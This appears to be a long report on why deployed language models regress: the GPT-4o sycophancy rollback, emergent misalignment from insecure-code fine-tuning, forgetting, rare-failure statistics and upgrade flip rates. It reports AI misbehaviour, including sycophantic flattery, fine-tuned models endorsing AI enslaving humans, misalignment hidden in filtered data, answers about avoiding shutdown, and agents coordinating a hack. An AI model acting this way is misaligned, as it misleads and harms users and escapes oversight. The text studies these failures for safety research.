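Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, showed nothing alarming, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mainly about tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

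The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward signal also used. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to score well on that feedback.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained over the weekend. Altman admitted that the personality had become "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

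This is good evidence that a developer with many tests can still miss a large side effect. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

### Training on insecure code

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence that narrow training can alter unrelated behaviour. The best-known example dates from early 2025, and the team later published an extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

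Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave violent or illegal advice.

To measure this, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones its developer never intended, 20% of the time. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

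They also trained three comparison models:

- one on secure code;
- one on examples of complying with harmful requests;
- one on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching.

None of these became misaligned in a similar way. The last comparison is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intention the examples imply. Giving someone flawed code without telling them looks malicious, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

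Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for replies laid out like the training data, such as inside a Python template. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers in this format. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only with ordinary chat questions could therefore miss the problem.

The 20% rate does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the team chose the eight questions. The team also acknowledges that its tests may not predict practical harm. Another limitation is that most of the training sets in this research are at least partly artificial. When another team trained models on incorrect answers written by people, the models did become broadly misaligned, but much of their output was incoherent.

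Several teams later investigated the cause and found patterns in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, that rise and fall with misaligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Betley and colleagues review, identified one they call a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened it, and it then became active on unrelated questions. Other teams reduced misalignment by suppressing such patterns. If many kinds of bad behaviour share a feature, it makes sense that training one of them brings out the rest.

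Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers might therefore be able to spot the risk before training, though this is far from an established test. They also tried different training schedules and found none that clearly gave better alignment for the same success in training.

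Misalignment seems easier to repair than to prevent. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on a fairly small number of good examples notably reduced its misalignment, even when the examples came from another subject. Mixing good examples into the training set also helped, since misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

Screening the data is less reliable. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences, removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a person reading its training data would have seen only ordinary numbers.

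### What a model forgets when it learns

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much it forgets depends heavily on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers supplied by the developer, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task, then measured its accuracy on that task and on several others, including two safety tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

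| Task the model was learning | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

Qwen 2.5 7B lost between 5.6 and 29.2 points on other tasks with supervised fine-tuning, and 0.2 points at most with reinforcement learning.

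Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning and proposed a general law to explain it. They claim that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_old(y) × ln(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant a question with two correct wordings, A and B. The old model gives each of them a probability of 45% and gives wrong answers 10% of the time. Two differently trained new models both cut the errors to 2%:

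| Model | Wording A | Wording B | Wrong answers | Divergence from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| New, keeping both wordings | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.08 |
| New, using almost only wording A | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.53 |

The new models are equally accurate, but one has moved much further from the old model, so the law predicts that it will forget more. Supervised fine-tuning can produce a large shift like this if the supplied answers all use wording A. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model closer to the old one, because it starts from answers the model already gives.

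Shenfeld and colleagues tested this first on a very small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could succeed in many different ways. They measured how much of its ability to recognise pictures of clothes it lost. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. When they constructed training labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the size of the shift matters more than the method.

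In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. That would still be very useful, because a developer could measure the divergence on the new task alone, without testing everything the model knew before.

Chen and colleagues also trace the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own current answers, but they report that the law linking divergence to forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They also found that removing an explicit penalty on divergence made little difference in most cases. This is consistent with the work of Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained without such a penalty and argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the old model anyway.

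The dispute may be narrower than it sounds. Even in the data supporting it, the law leaves 29% of the variation in language models unexplained, so some exceptions would be unsurprising. Its proponents attribute the unexplained variation to noisy measurements.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which individual questions would become negative flips, meaning that the old model answered them correctly and the new one did not. They studied five real updates between open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On harder mathematics and on code, measures of how far the output probabilities had shifted often improved the predictions. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the new model's confidence was a better guide. No measure was best for every update. The evidence on code is limited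 because one of the two programming tests had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

Divergence therefore looks like a useful warning sign, but a developer who relied on it and skipped the tests of old abilities would be taking a risk. A low score on those tests doesn't always mean the ability is gone. Earlier studies that Chen and colleagues cite found that a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt can sometimes restore it, though the shop's customers still get the wrong answer until then.

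### Whether larger models must be harder to maintain

Maintenance may get harder as models grow, although this is not certain. A larger model performs more functions with shared weights, so each change can disturb more of them. It also goes through more stages of training, which can interfere with one another. Its parts are harder to inspect, so engineers may struggle to find the cause of a fault.

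The experiments on insecure code and on forgetting provide good evidence for the sharing itself, but it is less clear whether its side effects get worse with model size. Betley and colleagues cite a study of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models gave more misaligned answers after narrow training, except in the Gemma family. Forgetting shows no such trend. Several earlier studies found that larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off between new and old abilities at every size.

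The GPT-4o update somewhat supports the point about training stages, if OpenAI's explanation is right. But the number of stages depends on the developer's methods as well as the size of the model. A small model can go through as many rounds of post-training as a large one.

The claim about inspection has the least evidence. Nobody can read even a small language model's weights like source code, so small models have no great advantage over large ones. Researchers have found features linked to misalignment in models of various sizes, but these experiments did not compare how hard the features were to find in small and large models.

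On the other hand, a larger model often knows more to begin with, so it may need a smaller change to learn something new. According to the formula for divergence, a model that already answers correctly 90% of the time can reach 98% with a divergence of 0.08, while one that starts at 50% needs at least 1.27. If forgetting increases with divergence, the model that starts out better should forget less.

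This argument depends on the disputed law and on larger models making smaller changes. The results at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters are discouraging, because the larger models started with better general abilities and still could not reach high accuracy on the new task without losing old skills. However, that experiment covered one subject and used supervised fine-tuning, where the supplied answers can shift even a capable model far from its usual wording. A fairer test would measure the divergence that models of different sizes need to reach the same accuracy with reinforcement learning.

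The forgetting experiments also stop at 14 billion parameters, about a seventeenth of the size of Qwen3-235B-A22B. Neither side of the argument has much direct evidence about the largest commercial models.

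## Why wide deployment turns rare failures into regular ones

A small chance of failure per answer produces many failures when a model gives millions of answers a day. Developers usually test far fewer answers before release, so they can miss a fault that users will encounter every day.

### Rate times volume

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of answers. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in every 100,000. The online shop's assistant, which answers 1,000 questions a day, would produce one about every 100 days. A provider that serves 100 million answers a day from the same model would produce about 1,000 every day.

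If each answer fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n test answers contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1 in 100,000:

| Test answers | Chance that the test misses the fault |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With a million queries a day and a harmful-answer rate of one in a million, there would be one harmful answer a day on average. The daily count would vary by chance, and about 37% of days would have none.

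Longer tasks also give a model more chances to fail. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions by itself, often hundreds in a row. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going badly wrong, a 200-action task will go badly wrong about once in 500 attempts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could produce many failures.

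### The rule of three

A test with no failures still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. Statisticians set the limit at the rate p that would produce no failures in n trials only 5% of the time, which they find by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the solution is about p = 3/n. By this "rule of three", after n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

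A developer who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure. A test of 1,000 prompts without a failure shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which would allow up to 300,000 failures a day at 100 million answers a day.

Nobody can read that many answers, so developers usually have another model grade them. The grader makes mistakes too. If the tested model fails once in 100,000 answers and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, a test of 300,000 answers produces about three real failures and 30 false alarms. People must then check the flagged answers, and they won't see the failures that the grader missed.

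### When test questions differ from real ones

The rule of three assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions that users will ask. Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 10% of messages that mix two languages, and that one real message in 10,000 mixes languages. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. If the shop's staff write all their test questions in English, they could run a million trials without finding this fault.

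Asking the same questions many times reveals a different kind of rare failure, although it doesn't solve the problem. Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests. When they generated one answer per request by always choosing the most probable next token, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test with one answer per request would make this model look much safer than it is for someone who keeps asking.

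The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. The team had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one request about demeaning people, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in 200 billion to one in 670. Estimates as low as the first are very uncertain, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that a result for one wording doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

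Forecasts based on real conversations can still underestimate how often a model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would behave. One misbehaviour was 21 times as common in deployment as forecast, apparently because the test environment differed from the live one.

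### Forecasting the worst cases from a small sample

Developers can't run billions of tests, but they can get more information from each one. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a pass-or-fail test records the same pass whether the chance that the model would have complied was one in a billion or one in ten.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the most dangerous query in a much larger set. They first measure the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score:

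ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Next they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

Here S is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are the fitted constants. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast score for the worst of n queries.

Here is an example with invented numbers and a test set of 1,000 queries:

| How rare the query is | Score | Chance of the unwanted behaviour | Basis |
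|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

In the test, the score rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer, and the forecast assumes this trend continues. If it does, the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about one time in five, even though no query in the test was likely to produce it.

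The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. The upper tail of one type, the Gumbel distribution, makes ln S a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel type partly by analogy with scaling laws. The theory does not guarantee that language models belong to this type, so the evidence has to come from how well the forecasts work.

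They tested it mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

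The average error was still a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands when averaged on a log scale. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in absolute terms. The forecasts also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

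Another experiment is closer to the shop's situation. The team generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different trades and personalities, then gave the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

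Jones and colleagues list several limits of their forecast. It relies on a line fitted to only ten scores, so the result depends on which queries happen to be in the test. They checked it against query sets at most a thousand times larger than the test, while a popular service handles billions of queries. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, although attackers change their methods once they see what works.

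Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method fails consistently. They used real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low even though the later set of prompts was only eight times the size of the test set.

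One cause Schwarzer and Niekum identify is the problem with the two-language messages. If a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other queries. A better formula can't help much when common queries carry little information about the rare ones, so they propose training the model until the forecast fits it. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 with very little change to the model. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

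Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure each probability with fewer samples. They sample from a version of the model that they have deliberately made unsafe, then correct for the difference. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the real model is a thousand times less likely to give that answer. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the real model would probably have contained no harmful answer. The method needs access to the weights, so the shop could not use it on a hosted model.

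### When many products fail together

Besides the number of failures, it matters whether they happen at the same time. Suppose 100 shops each have an assistant that breaks down on 1% of days. If the breakdowns are independent, about one shop has trouble on a typical day. If all the shops use the same model and it causes every breakdown, then on 99 days out of 100 none of the assistants fail, and on the other day all 100 do. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but when every assistant fails at once, customers can't go to another shop for help, and all the shops need extra staff on the same day.

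Algorithmic monoculture, named after the farming practice of planting a single crop, is widespread reliance on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that, even without a sudden breakdown, a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall despite being more accurate for each member alone. Suppose two employers choose in turn from the same applicants, using a shared ranking that wrongly puts a weak applicant second. The employer that chooses second will probably hire that person. With a separate ranking, it might have avoided the mistake, even if that ranking was slightly less accurate in general.

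Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. They excluded questions that either model got right because two good models will often agree on right answers.

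| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. If that pattern continues, different providers' models may become more alike in their mistakes as they improve.

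Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Comparing models with people partly addresses this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

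These shared mistakes limit what a customer gains from consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. A second provider therefore protects the shop well against an outage, but less well against a wrong answer.

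Correlated errors also affect the tests. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A developer who uses a similar model to grade 300,000 answers may therefore find no errors even though the product makes some.

### Why a shared model may be easier to repair

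Much of the research on monoculture concerns hiring, where the case against it is weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% (0.75^20) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

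Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If the first employer rejects the runner-up, the next one can hire that person, so the same number of people end up without work. Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now joins Hedden in arguing that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, though both accept that a single algorithm loses some of the information several different ones would provide. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market.

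When the shop's assistant gives one customer a wrong answer, no other customer gets a right answer as a result, so the argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to it.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that faults may be easier to detect and eliminate when outcomes depend on one algorithm, and this argument does apply. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a shop whose own model answers 1,000 questions a day sees a failure about every 100 days and may never notice a pattern. If 100 such shops share a model and report failures to its provider, the provider hears of one a day on average, and it can repair the model once for all of them instead of each shop needing its own repair. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI restored the old version for everyone in about a day.

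A bad repair to a shared model is dangerous because its side effects also reach every customer, unless the provider releases the repair to a small share of users first. A shared model is therefore safest when its provider is good at finding faults and careful about fixing them, but customers can do little to ensure either.

### Many copies acting together

Multiplying a failure rate by a volume also assumes that each copy of a model behaves as it would alone, which is false when copies affect one another. Suppose the shop's customers use agents to book deliveries, and each agent picks the cheapest slot. A single agent passes every test, but when 10,000 copies choose at the same moment, they all pick the same slot and the courier can't serve them all.

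People who gain by choosing differently from one another would probably spread out, but language models may not. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of simulated freight markets, cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues (2026) in which human players diverged when the game rewarded them for differing, while models kept making similar choices. It also cites work by Ashery and colleagues (2025), in which groups of interacting models settled on shared conventions with no central coordination. In the freight simulation, the models' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's rules. A test would therefore have to reproduce the conditions the models operate under as well as the group of models.

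In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models.

A developer has to run many copies together to look for group behaviour before release, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of copies. Ten copies form 45 pairs, while 1,000 copies form almost 500,000.

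## How often an upgrade breaks what worked

An upgrade can raise the average score and still break cases that used to work, so finding those cases requires comparing the old and new versions case by case. Researchers who did this found that the share of all cases that broke ranged from under 2% to 28%, depending on the upgrade and the task.

### Positive and negative flips

Besides negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, an upgrade usually causes positive flips, where a wrong answer becomes right. Suppose the online shop keeps 1,000 test questions for its assistant. The old model answers 800 of them correctly and the new one 840:

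| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 (negative flips) |
| Old version wrong | 90 (positive flips) | 110 |

The old version's 800 correct answers are the 750 that both versions got right plus the 50 negative flips. The new version's 840 are the same 750 plus the 90 positive flips. The 750 cancel out when the shop subtracts one total from the other:

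840 − 800 = 90 − 50 = 40

Dividing by the number of cases gives a rule that holds for any upgrade:

change in accuracy = (positive flips / all cases) − (negative flips / all cases)

Here the change is 9% − 5% = 4 percentage points. The two accuracy figures alone don't show how many flips there were, since anywhere from none to all of the new version's 160 wrong answers could be negative flips. If accuracy falls, however, the rule gives a minimum, so a drop from 800 correct answers to 760 means at least 40 negative flips.

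The 50 negative flips are 5% of all cases, but 6.25% of the cases that the old version got right. The second rate matters more to the shop because it is the chance that the upgrade breaks a correct answer. The two rates differ most when the old version was weak. If it had got only 200 cases right, 50 negative flips would still be 5% of all cases but 25% of those it got right.

Researchers use the name "negative flip rate" for two different measures. Sheng and Lu, for example, divide the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right, while the earliest studies divide it by the number of all cases.

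### Flips from retraining the same model

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues measured updates this way for programs that recognise images. They compared two copies of one network, trained on the same pictures but from different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. Since their accuracy was equal, gains and losses had to balance, so replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of all pictures without improving overall accuracy.

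A large improvement in accuracy doesn't remove the problem. When a much more accurate network replaced AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, about 3% of all pictures were still negative flips, meaning that the old network classified them correctly and the new one didn't.

Yan and colleagues also proposed a way to compare upgrades whose accuracy differs:

relative rate = negative flips as a share of all cases / (old accuracy × new error rate)

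The denominator is the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent. For the shop it is 0.80 × 0.16 = 12.8%, so the relative rate is 5 / 12.8, or 39%. Two training runs of a smaller image network had a relative rate of 30%. The versions shared many correct answers, but far from all of them.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. They used BERT, a small language model that developers adapt to sort text into categories in a last stage of training. Repeating only that stage with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of all cases in four tasks.

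On the task of deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but negative flips made up 2.8% of all cases, about eight times the gain. By the rule above, positive flips must have been about 3.2%. A developer who saw only the accuracy would think the upgrade had changed almost nothing, although about 6% of the results had switched between right and wrong.

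*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) extended the measurement to tasks where the output is a whole structure, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar. Changing only the random seed caused negative flips on at least 1.55% of all cases. After some upgrades, up to three in ten of the new model's errors were negative flips. The share is similar in the shop's hypothetical upgrade, where 50 of the new model's 160 errors were negative flips.

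### Twenty-three model versions and two fixed prompts

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on commercial chatbot models. It studies models as relevance judges, which grade how well a passage of text answers a search query. The shop could use such a model to check whether its search brings up the right help page.

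The team kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. They tested 23 versions in six product lines: Google's Gemini Flash and Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT Mini and GPT Nano, and the open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The queries and passages came from two public test collections (2019 and 2020) in which people had graded each passage from 0 to 3. A model's judgment counted as correct only if it matched the human grade exactly.

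They used two prompting methods:

- UMBRELA asks the model for a grade in one prompt, with written criteria and steps to follow.
- EXAM has a model write a set of exam questions for each query. The judge then rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each question, and a formula turns the ratings into a grade. The team had the oldest version in each product line write the questions and reused them for all later versions, so that only the judge changed.

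Newer versions were not consistently better. Gemini Flash Lite improved with each release, but Gemini Flash rose and then levelled off or declined. Qwen's results with EXAM varied widely between versions. On the 2019 collection, exact agreement fell from 47.87% with Qwen 2.5 to 15.15% with Qwen 3, then rose to 56.43% with Qwen 3.5.

The same upgrade could also produce a better judge with one prompt and a worse one with the other. On the 2019 collection, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement from 55.80% to 35.63% with the UMBRELA prompt but raised it from 38.95% to 45.06% with the EXAM prompt.

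Yu and colleagues then counted the negative flips over both collections together. They describe the 28.0% rate for the GPT upgrade with UMBRELA as a share of the judgments that GPT-4o mini had got right, but that can't be right given their own accuracy figures. GPT-4o mini was right about 58% of the time, so negative flips would make up only about 16% of all judgments (28% of 58%). Exact agreement fell by 20 to 22 points, which requires negative flips on at least 20% of all judgments.

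The Llama results also make sense only if the negative flip rate is a share of all judgments. The reported rate was 6.7% for upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 21.8% for going back. Every negative flip in the downgrade is a positive flip in the upgrade, so the upgrade should gain 21.8 − 6.7 = 15.1 points. The measured gains were 13.0 points on one collection and 16.9 on the other.

The last column of this table converts the rates into shares of the judgments the old version got right. It gives a range where the old version's accuracy differed between the two collections.

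| Upgrade | Prompt | Change in exact agreement, 2019 / 2020 (points) | Negative flips, share of all judgments | Negative flips, share of formerly correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | UMBRELA | +1.6 / −0.4 | 2.3% | 4–5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 | UMBRELA | +4.9 / +9.1 | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 | EXAM | +7.4 / +1.2 | 11.5% | 22–26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | UMBRELA | +7.3 / +3.1 | 5.7% | 10–12% |
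| Llama 3 to 3.1 | UMBRELA | +13.0 / +16.9 | 6.7% | 28–29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | UMBRELA | −15.4 / −10.7 | 22.6% | 38–39% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | UMBRELA | −20.2 / −21.6 | 28.0% | 46–50% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | EXAM | +6.1 / +1.0 | 11.5% | 23–30% |

Even without the flip counts, the fall in GPT's agreement on the 2019 collection shows that much had broken:

(55.80 − 35.63) / 55.80 = 36%

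Nearly half of the judgments that had matched the human grade no longer did with GPT-5 mini. The share was above the 36% minimum because the new model also corrected some of the old version's mistakes.

The Llama row shows how a better average can hide losses. Agreement rose sharply, yet the upgrade broke more than a quarter of the judgments that Llama 3 had gotten right. That loss looks modest as a share of all judgments only because Llama 3 had gotten so few right.

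Small updates seem safer. Google released Gemini Flash 3.5 to 3.8 between May and September 2026, and UMBRELA's flip rate fell to 2.3% for the last update. Yu and colleagues also found that EXAM usually produced more flips than UMBRELA. They suggest that a small change in one of EXAM's many steps can change the final grade. EXAM produced fewer flips than UMBRELA in the GPT upgrade, possibly because its detailed questions kept the new version closer to the intended standard.

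Yu and colleagues warn against going back to an older, cheaper version, since downgrades often lose more correct answers than upgrades do. This follows from the rule for flips and isn't a separate effect of switching. If the new version is more accurate on a task, returning to the old one must lose more correct answers than it gains.

To check whether some of the changes were random, the team ran each Gemini Flash version three times on the 2019 collection. Exact agreement varied by less than 0.1 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the large changes in accuracy. But the team reported only averages, which can stay steady while individual judgments flip in opposite directions, so it is unclear how much of the 2.3% rate is noise. The team did not repeat the GPT runs.

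### What went wrong in the newer versions

Yu and colleagues looked for the causes of regressions in the Gemini Flash results on the 2019 collection. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the query, the passage, the human grade and the written reasoning of both versions, and asked where the newer version had gone wrong. It classified 4,933 regressions from UMBRELA and 6,854 from EXAM.

With UMBRELA, the most common cause (31.3%) was that the newer version gave too much weight to one keyword, condition or side topic. Another 13.9% came from applying the criteria too strictly, such as failing a good passage that lacked one minor detail, and 4.6% came from badly formatted output.

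EXAM failed in different ways. In a third of its regressions, the newer version graded a slightly relevant passage as completely irrelevant. In 18.3%, its reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted that reasoning. In another 14.2%, it overrated a passage that mentioned the topic only in passing.

If these diagnoses are right, many of the failures have little to do with understanding the text. The shop could fix badly formatted output with a few lines of code, and could perhaps correct an overly strict grader by rewriting the criteria.

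The evidence for the causes is weaker than for the flips. The researchers checked only 50 of the diagnoses by hand, and the model that made them was one of the versions in the study. The researchers also gave it the human grade and instructed it to find a failure, so it may have supplied reasons for differences that were due only to chance.

### Replacing the search component

The shop's assistant can lose correct answers even if its language model stays the same. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied what happens when a team replaces the search component. The old component was BM25, a long-established formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The replacements were three neural search models, BGE, E5 and SPLADE, which can also match passages that use different words.

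A search counted as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results. The researchers tried five cut-offs, from the top result alone to the top 50. In all 45 combinations of search model, question collection and cut-off, the replacement succeeded on more questions overall than BM25 but failed on some where BM25 had succeeded.

On the Natural Questions collection, BM25 found a relevant passage in its top ten for 1,600 of 3,452 questions, and E5 did so for 2,959. E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions where BM25 had failed, but failed on 63 where BM25 had succeeded. Those 63 questions are 1.8% of all questions and 3.9% of BM25's successes.

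Irankhah and Arif report flips as a share of BM25's successes. These are the ranges for the three replacements:

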